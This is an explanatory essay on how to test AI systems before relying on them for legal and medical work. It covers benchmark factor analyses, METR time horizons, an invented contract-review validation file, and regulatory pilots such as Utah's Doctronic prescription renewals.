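This doesn't rule out a general ability. Larger models might be more capable in general, which would raise all three scores, or they might have separately learned more law, more medicine and more about spreadsheets. Both explanations fit the table, and factor analysis alone can't show which is right. Training date can have the same effect as size, because developers tend to improve many things at once between model generations. Shared training data can too. If 50 of the models in a sample are modified versions of one original, they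 inherit many of its strengths and weaknesses, so they provide far fewer than 50 independent observations. The experiment with extra training in contract law would help, because if the trained copy also got better at diagnosis, that would be evidence that the two skills have something in common.

### Separating scale from ability

Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models and found that one factor accounted for about 66% of the variation in benchmark results. They named it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, suspected that such factors mostly reflect model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values that a model learns in training). He tested this on 4,395 open models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of multiple-choice puzzles such as parsing logical formulas and detecting sarcasm.

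His structured capabilities model has two layers. Each of five abilities depends partly on the logarithm of the model's size and partly on other things. Each task score then depends on the abilities, plus an error peculiar to the task. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, and even a hopeless model gets some multiple-choice questions right by luck, so Kearns first converts each accuracy *b* to a scale based on

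log[(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *b*)],

where *c* is the accuracy expected from guessing.

A standard factor analysis of the raw scores found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the shared variation. Kearns's model converts the scores and includes size, and its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that including size reveals the dominant factor to be illusory. But when he converted the scores and left size out, the split was 41%, 37% and 14%, which suggests that the conversion broke up the dominant factor and that size made almost no difference to the split. The split also depends on how the analyst rotates the factors, because different rotations can fit the same data equally well. Adding size improved two measures that balance fit against complexity, but made the absolute fit slightly worse.

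A simpler calculation in the same thesis is more informative about general ability. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 when Kearns controlled for model size. Size therefore explains part of the correlation, but models that do well for their size on one task still tend to do well on others. Some of the remaining correlation may come from shared ancestry, since the leaderboard's thousands of models have only 64 distinct architectures.

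Kearns also tested prediction by hiding one task at a time and estimating each model's abilities from the other 18. He used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the hidden task to learn how scores on it depended on those abilities, then predicted the scores of the top 20%. This is a demanding test because the top 20% all scored higher than the models he learned from.

| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
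|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.156 |
| An earlier method that summarizes scores without allowing for error in each test | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Kearns's model beat the earlier method on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated, although both methods predicted the same tasks. Pairing the published errors task by task gives a *p* of about 0.18, which is still weak evidence. About 70% of the difference in average error comes from a single task on working out when events happened.

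Both methods improve on size alone by much more than they differ from each other. With either method, results on some puzzles clearly help predict results on others. But all 19 tasks come from one benchmark and share a format, so the experiment can't show whether the same scores would predict how well a model advises a tenant.

### Time horizons

METR compares models by human working time, a single quantity that outsiders can easily understand. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model usually works several times faster than the person.

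*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, and METR later expanded the set to 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. For 29% of the tasks it lacked a usable timing and relied on an expert's estimate. Agents then attempt each task several times. The fitted curve in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) can be written as

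*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The length of task at which the model succeeds with probability *p* is then *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of little more than one hour, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. The formula then gives these lengths:

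| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours |
| 95% | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 20 seconds |

The last two rows are extrapolations and may be far off. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring a 99% horizon would take many more very short tasks, and the result would be very sensitive to broken tasks and the choice of method. Even so, the table shows why a law firm can't infer from a 12-hour horizon that it can hand over a day's work. If the firm needs 95% of the results to be right, the relevant horizon is far shorter, and METR's data barely constrain it.

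A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate can vary widely between tasks of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm could safely use the model on the first third if it knew which tasks those were, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

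People fail too, so a fixed success rate may be the wrong standard. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest tasks on which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. By that measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. Comparing models with people is fairer in principle, but METR's testers had little background on each task, so their success rate is a poor guide to that of a lawyer who has known the client for years.

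### How precise the latest horizons are

Agents now complete so many of METR's tasks that the time horizon estimates for the best models are very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. METR found that leaving out the tasks it had made public reduced the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes. METR also tried changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task under 15 minutes. Although this hypothetical model is strictly better, its estimated horizon fell to 9 hours, because the fitted curve could drop more steeply without the failures on short tasks.

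In May 2026, METR warned that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) updated the results in November. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the new set includes much longer tasks, GPT-6 Astra can finish ones that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models still fell short of people on work that depends on judgment. Progress has been faster than informed people expected. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with only a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours.

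The same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models and allowed the relation between human time and difficulty to be nonlinear. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result makes it risky to assume that human time will track difficulty in the same way for month-long tasks or in another profession.

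METR found similar exponential growth in time horizons in other domains, but the horizons themselves were very different. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. If a model had a 40-hour horizon in software, a horizon two orders of magnitude shorter in some kind of office work would be 24 minutes. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did worse when tasks were messier or when people judged the work as a whole. Converting a software horizon into a legal or medical one therefore requires timing lawyers or doctors on their own tasks.

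### Predicting success from what a task demands

Human time is a crude measure of difficulty, since a task may take two hours because it requires obscure knowledge, careful logic or a lot of reading. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rate these demands separately. They wrote rubrics that score questions from 0 to "5 or more" on each of 18 demands, including logical reasoning, verbal comprehension, understanding other people's minds, and several kinds of knowledge. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

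The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge. Comparing a model's abilities with a question's demands can explain a failure as well as predict it. If a question needs level 4 logic and level 1 knowledge, and the model is at level 2 on both, weak logic is the likely cause. Adding harder questions to the test would lower the model's average score but should leave its estimated ability about the same.

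To predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each model, using the 18 ratings and how hard the answer is to guess. They measured how well each program separated successes from failures. A result of 0.84 means that, given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program assigned the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time. Guessing at random, or predicting the model's average score for every question, gives 0.5.

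| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | A language model trained to predict success from the text |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from tasks already tested | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Whole benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | Much lower than on tested tasks |

The demand ratings had no advantage on familiar tasks, but they carried over better to unfamiliar ones. This is some of the best evidence that success on particular tasks can be informative about others. *Scales++* (2025) uses similar ratings to choose smaller sets of test questions, and a firm could use them to find which demands of its own work a benchmark doesn't test.

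Accuracy still fell with distance, and it fell most for the reasoning models, which most resemble today's systems. A new profession would be a bigger step than any in the table, because even the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues left out of training consist of written questions, like those used for training. Few of the benchmarks tested anything like an agent's work, and only about 300 questions made substantial demands on understanding other people. A program trained on these data could learn almost nothing about what happens when a client is evasive or a colleague changes the instructions halfway through.

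The scales may also be too broad to support claims about professional competence. A single scale for applied knowledge covers medicine, law, education, business and agriculture. If a question about drug interactions and one about evictions had the same ratings, the program would predict the same chance of success on both, even for a model that knew a lot of medicine and little housing law. A developer could split the scale, but would then need enough tested legal questions to calibrate the new one, and by then it would have tested the model on law directly.

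### A test that would divide optimists and sceptics

Optimists about transfer can point out that models that do well on some tests mostly do well on others, even after allowing for size, and that time horizons have grown steadily and at similar rates in several domains. The Epoch Capabilities Index takes this idea furthest by summarizing many benchmarks in one number. If that is possible, the number probably also helps predict how models will do on a new benchmark.

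Sceptics reply that the index score leaves out differences that matter to buyers. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164, but Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra trails on software, 164 to 167. Two newer models have since topped the index, and neither met Epoch's staff standard in the test on real work that Hong describes.

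Sceptics also doubt that abilities correlate in AI systems as they do in people. Freiesleben cites studies suggesting that language models can be strong at reasoning and weak at working memory, two abilities that are closely related in people. Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmark tasks by the leading theory of human cognitive abilities and could not get an acceptable fit. Freiesleben would still start from that theory, because people will understand "reasoning" in its human sense whatever a developer intends. Kearns thinks that applying it to AI systems would distort both the theory and the results. Freiesleben's concern seems more pressing for claims made to the public, because a client who is told that a system is a competent lawyer will assume that it also has a lawyer's ordinary abilities.

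Much of this evidence fits both views, so a useful test needs advance predictions about work that developers haven't aimed at. Court clerks' work would suit, since Mercor found that benchmarks hardly cover it. Researchers could take 20 open models released within the same six months, with known sizes and a wide range of general scores. Before running them, they would publish a predicted ranking based on the general scores and a predicted success rate for each model based on the demands of the work. Experienced clerks would then grade the models' work on 200 randomly chosen past assignments, mixed with other clerks' work and with names removed.

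An optimist should expect the ranking to hold, with a correlation of perhaps 0.7 or more, and the success rates to be close to the predictions. A sceptic should expect the general scores to add little to what model size already predicts, and the success rates to be well below the predictions because clerks rely on abilities that the benchmarks did not test. Twenty models would be enough to distinguish a strong relation from none, since an observed correlation of 0.7 would have a 95% interval of about 0.37 to 0.87.

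The general scores might also rank the models well while the predicted success rates are much too high, which is the most likely result on present evidence. When researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test, the original scores likewise ranked the models well but overstated their accuracy. If that happens here, a court could use general scores to decide which models to try, but it would still have to test them on its own work before relying on one.

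## Deciding what may be claimed and for how long

How much testing a firm, court or clinic needs before it relies on an AI system depends on what happens to the system's mistakes. Suppose the system makes a serious error in a share *e* of its documents, and someone catches a share *c* of those errors in time. The share of documents that do harm is then *e*(1 − *c*). If the user will tolerate a harmful share of at most *t*, the highest acceptable error rate is

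*e* = *t*/(1 − *c*).

The table applies this to three uses, with *t* set at 1% and invented values for the share caught.

| Use | Who can catch an error | Who is harmed otherwise | Share caught | Highest acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting for review | A lawyer or doctor | The client or patient, who can hold the reviewer responsible | 80% | 5% |
| Advising the public | The person asking, who can seldom tell | The same person | 10% | 1.1% |
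| Acting alone | Nobody, until afterward | The client or patient | 0% | 1% |

If a test finds serious errors in 8 of 400 documents, the error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 4%. This result justifies using the system to draft documents for review, but neither of the other uses. A 1% tolerance would also be too high for many actions a system takes on its own, such as issuing a prescription that could kill someone.

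The three uses need different kinds of evidence too. A firm that wants drafts has to measure how many of the system's errors its own lawyers catch. The operator of a public advice service has to test it with ordinary people, as in the Oxford study of medical chatbots. A system that acts alone needs enough trials to rule out rare errors, and a way to stop it or reverse what it has done.

### A validation file for a contract-review system

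The facts and figures in this example are invented. A manufacturer's legal department receives about 3,000 supplier contracts a year. It wants an AI system to flag terms that could hurt the company, and it keeps a file of the evidence.

| Entry | What the file contains |
|---|---|
| Claim | When a company lawyer checks the report from version 3.2, fewer than 1% of supplier contracts go to signature with a serious problem that nobody noticed |
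| Excluded work | Contracts worth over £500,000, construction contracts, foreign law, negotiation, and advice on whether to sign |
| Task sample | 400 contracts drawn at random from last year's eligible ones, none of them public |
| Scoring | Two lawyers list each contract's problems without seeing the system's report, and a third settles disagreements. A problem is serious if it could cost over £10,000 |
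| Test result | The system misses a serious problem in 8 contracts. Other company lawyers, working without it, miss one in 14 |
| Consistency | In 93 of 100 contracts run five times each, the system flags the same serious problems every time |
| Field results | Over four months and 1,000 contracts, the system misses a serious problem in 20. The reviewing lawyers catch 17 of these |
| Error severity | The three uncaught problems could have cost £12,000, £15,000 and £40,000 |
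| Withdrawal | The claim lapses after 12 months, after any change of model, tools or users, or when a monthly audit of 100 contracts finds two uncaught serious problems |

The claim rests mainly on the field results. Three uncaught problems in 1,000 contracts is a rate of 0.3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1% to 0.9%, so the department can claim a rate below 1%, though only narrowly. These figures required a second lawyer to recheck all 1,000 contracts, and that lawyer may have missed some problems too. The department could plant a few known problems to find out how many the second check misses.

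The test result is weaker evidence. The difference between 8 and 14 misses could easily be due to chance, so the file doesn't support a claim that the system beats the company's lawyers. Given the consistency entry, a clean report might not be clean on a second run.

If the developer changed the claim to "competent as a lawyer", the file would lack most of the evidence needed to support it. The 400 contracts bear on only a few of the 179 tasks that American bar examiners listed for new lawyers. The file would have no scoring scheme for interviewing a client or advising on a settlement, no practitioner baseline outside one company's legal department, and no field results from clients other than the employer. The severity scale covers only financial loss, but a criminal defendant can lose their freedom. A monthly audit of supplier contracts would not reveal that the system's advice on child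 custody had become worse.

The entry for excluded work would need its own evidence. A competent lawyer can turn down a tax case but has to recognize that it is one, and nobody has tested whether the system would recognize one. The error rate would also change, because people expect a competent lawyer to work without a colleague rechecking every document. The relevant figure for contracts would be the system's own 2% rather than the 0.3% that remained after review.

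### How authorities decide now

The regulators who have considered such systems have mostly judged a particular use.

| Authority | What it decides | Evidence it asks for | Task or profession? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England's solicitors' regulator | Whether an AI-based firm may provide legal services | Sound processes, accountable solicitors and insurance | Neither directly: it authorizes a firm, which for now handles small debt claims |
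| Utah's AI policy office | Whether to waive a rule for one company's product | Safeguards, then agreement with clinicians in stages | A defined set of tasks |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Whether a company may market software that counts as a medical device | Safety and effectiveness for its intended use | A stated use |
| European Union | Whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk | Training compute, benchmark results, number of users and similar measures | Neither |

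The Solicitors Regulation Authority authorized Garfield AI in 2025, before the firm's trial win. The regulator sought assurance that the firm could check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, because it might invent citations, and it takes a step only when the client approves it. The regulator also required closer oversight of claims during the launch, and named solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces. According to the Law Gazette, approval took eight months.

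The SRA's announcement mentions no test score or minimum success rate. Barring case law is still a sensible precaution, because it removes a known hazard without anyone having to measure it. Client approval is a weaker safeguard, since a café owner will notice if the debt is wrong but probably not if the letter omits a legal argument. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes a service for debts of up to £10,000, with small claims over housing disrepair as a possible next step. Those claims involve different law and facts, so success with unpaid invoices would be weak evidence that the service could handle them.

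### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has published much more about how its system performs. Its AI policy office can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2025 the two agencies allowed the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Its system verifies the patient's identity and current medication, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in health. It either renews the prescription for up to 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

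Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), physicians check every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients they check every renewal after it is sent, and from then on they check a sample of 5% to 10% each month. The office has since changed the first threshold to 250 prescriptions in each group of medications, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is an improvement, because under the old rule 250 renewals of blood-pressure pills could have moved blood thinners to the next stage too. But even 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out only serious-error rates above about 1.2%.

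Doctronic's best-known figure comes from urgent care, not prescription renewals. Fortune (2026) reports the company's statement that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time. In Doctronic's proposal to the state, that figure is the share of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the treatment plans agreed. The leading diagnoses matched in only 81%. Treating a new complaint and renewing an old prescription can go wrong in different ways, so neither figure is good evidence about renewals.

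The pilot itself provides better evidence. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the first five months, in which the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raises the figure to 97%. That is generous, because the second physicians saw only cases in which the first had not agreed with the AI, and they would probably have questioned some of the other 91% too.

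The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the system had gathered. If the system failed to ask about a symptom, they might never learn of it. The American College of Physicians (ACP) makes the related objection that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe for independent use. The state has begun an independent evaluation, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' existing health records. Such access would let reviewers check what patients say against earlier clinicians' findings.

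In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. It warned that patients who keep refilling prescriptions without an assessment can stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, mainly because a physician was still approving every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the pilot is best compared with ordinary renewals. The state could do this by offering the service to randomly chosen patients and tracking their health alongside that of patients who weren't offered it.

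The signed plan doesn't include such a comparison. It lists rates to track, including those for approvals, agreement with physicians and requests for human review, but sets no pass mark for them. The later measures are patient satisfaction and speed. About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but the office had no robust evidence of benefit.

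*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Utah approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026), published the same month, describes a service from Nolla Health that may start treatment, but only for acne and with three stages of physician review. Choosing a first treatment requires a diagnosis, so Doctronic's results on prescription renewals can't substitute for evidence about starting treatment.

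### Federal and European rules

Whether software is a medical device under US law depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. Software that gives a clinician recommendations can be exempt from FDA regulation if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for them. Software that advises patients directly does not get this exemption. The reason for the distinction is that clinicians are better able than patients to catch an error, although a busy clinician may not review the reasoning.

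The FDA has more experience of weighing such evidence than any other federal agency, but it has left the decision on Utah's pilot to the state. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that the agency considered the matter outside its purview, and the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that it had signaled no plan to intervene.

The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission can also designate a model after considering benchmark results, the number of users and other criteria. High scores can therefore lead to extra duties for the developer to assess and reduce risks. The classification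 does not establish that the model is competent at anything, so a developer would be misusing it by citing it as proof of professional skill.

### Licensing an AI system as a practitioner

Utah stresses that its agreements do not license AI companies to practice a profession, but officials are considering an arrangement closer to licensing. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for its medical board, lists four possible long-term arrangements. Under one modeled on physicians' licenses, the FDA would evaluate the system's training, the state would monitor it during a "digital residency", and the licensing division would oversee it from then on. The other three rely on collaboration with physicians, structured trials, or checks throughout a model's life.

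A residency has clear advantages over an exam. Supervisors see how the system handles incomplete records and confused patients, and can extend its responsibilities gradually. If the license had to be renewed, the company would also have a deadline for producing new evidence.

But a residency justifies a broad license for a doctor partly because examiners can assume the doctor has many other abilities. A system that has completed 1,000 supervised renewals has shown that it can handle renewals. A license limited to that task would be reasonable, though it would differ from Utah's present agreements mainly in lasting longer. A license to practice medicine would need evidence from supervised work across medicine.

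Accountability is harder to copy from human licensing. Software has no livelihood to lose with a license, as a doctor does, so any penalty has to fall on people or companies. Utah requires every prescription to carry a physician's name and requires insurance or self-insurance for AI-related harm, and patients can still sue. But in the Doctronic agreement, the licensing division also promised not to enforce certain rules on unprofessional conduct against physicians merely for being the named prescriber, provided they had no direct contact with the patient. That is fair to a physician who never saw the case, but it makes the name on the prescription a weaker safeguard than it appears. In England, the conditions the SRA announced for Garfield AI include no such exemption for its named solicitors.

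Existing law may not fit either. In *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*, Quarles asks whether legal definitions of a "practitioner" already exclude AI, and how far a pharmacist is responsible for checking a renewal that AI approved.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objects that staged pilots replace continuous human review with occasional review. If physicians check a random 5% of renewals, on average 20 dangerous ones will go out for each one they check, and they still have to recognize the danger. Sampling can reveal that a system has a problem, but it protects few of the patients affected.

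John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Fortune that even a small error rate can cause real harm at scale. Scale alone doesn't make a system worse than doctors, who would make just as many dangerous errors if they treated the same patients and had the same error rate. But one fault in a widely used system can affect every patient who takes a certain combination of drugs. If someone finds the fault, the company can correct it everywhere at once. A licensing authority would therefore need to look for groups of similar errors as well as the overall rate.

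### When the evidence expires

A doctor is still the same person after finishing a residency, but a company can replace a model overnight. Evidence can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The table again uses the invented contract-review system as its example.

| Change | What the old evidence may no longer show |
|---|---|
| New model version | How often the system misses a problem, and which kinds it misses |
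| New tools | Whether it reads the whole contract, for example if new software drops the appendices |
| New users | How many of its errors people catch |
| New law | Whether the answers that graders counted as correct still are |

Suppose the company lets purchasing staff check the reports instead of lawyers, and they catch 30% of the serious misses instead of 85%. The system still misses a problem in 2% of contracts, but the share of contracts signed with a missed problem rises from 0.3% to 1.4%, so the claim is false. A new law, by contrast, might affect only one clause. The department could then rewrite the relevant answers, retest the contracts containing that clause, and keep the rest of the evidence.

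Utah may soon face a change of this kind. Physicians thought that 31% of the cases Doctronic's system escalated had not needed escalation, and co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. To do that safely, the system would have to distinguish those cases from the 69% that physicians thought it was right to escalate. The 91% agreement rate applies to the current, more cautious version, and physicians might agree less often with the borderline approvals that tuning would add.

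Full retesting repeats the whole file with new contracts. It is the best choice when the use or the users change, but it would take the department another four months, with a second lawyer rechecking everything. Few organizations could do that for every update.

A test of equivalence takes less work. The department runs both versions on the same 400 contracts and checks whether the new one is worse by more than an agreed margin. Suppose each version misses a serious problem in 8 contracts, 5 of them the same for both. Each then misses 3 that the other catches, so they differ on 6 contracts, and the standard error of the difference is about (√6)/400, or 0.6 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from 1.2 points better to 1.2 points worse, so equal scores don't prove that the versions are equally good. Narrowing the interval to half a point either way would take about 2,300 contracts.

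The department may not need that precision, because its lawyers check the reports. If the new version's miss rate were 3.2% and lawyers still caught 85% of the misses, about 0.5% of contracts would be signed with a serious problem, which is within the claim. But the lawyers may have learned where the old version tends to fail, and could catch fewer of the new version's misses. If they caught only 60%, the figure would be 1.3%. A short field trial should therefore follow the equivalence test. A system acting alone would need the larger test, because no reviewer would catch its additional errors.

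Continuous monitoring can catch changes that nobody announced, such as suppliers adopting a new standard contract. The file's rule suspends the system if a monthly audit of 100 contracts finds two uncaught problems. At the trial's rate of 0.3%, the rule would cause a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the rate rose to 3%, the audit would have an 80% chance of detecting the rise in the first month, but seven or eight defective contracts would already have been sent for signature. A rise to 1% would take about four months to detect on average. Monitoring is therefore a poor substitute for testing a known change in advance, especially where a single error can't be undone.

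US law lets medical device makers agree on some of this with the FDA beforehand. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application each time. A buyer can put similar terms in its contract with an AI supplier, including advance notice of any new version and the right to keep using the old one until testing is finished.
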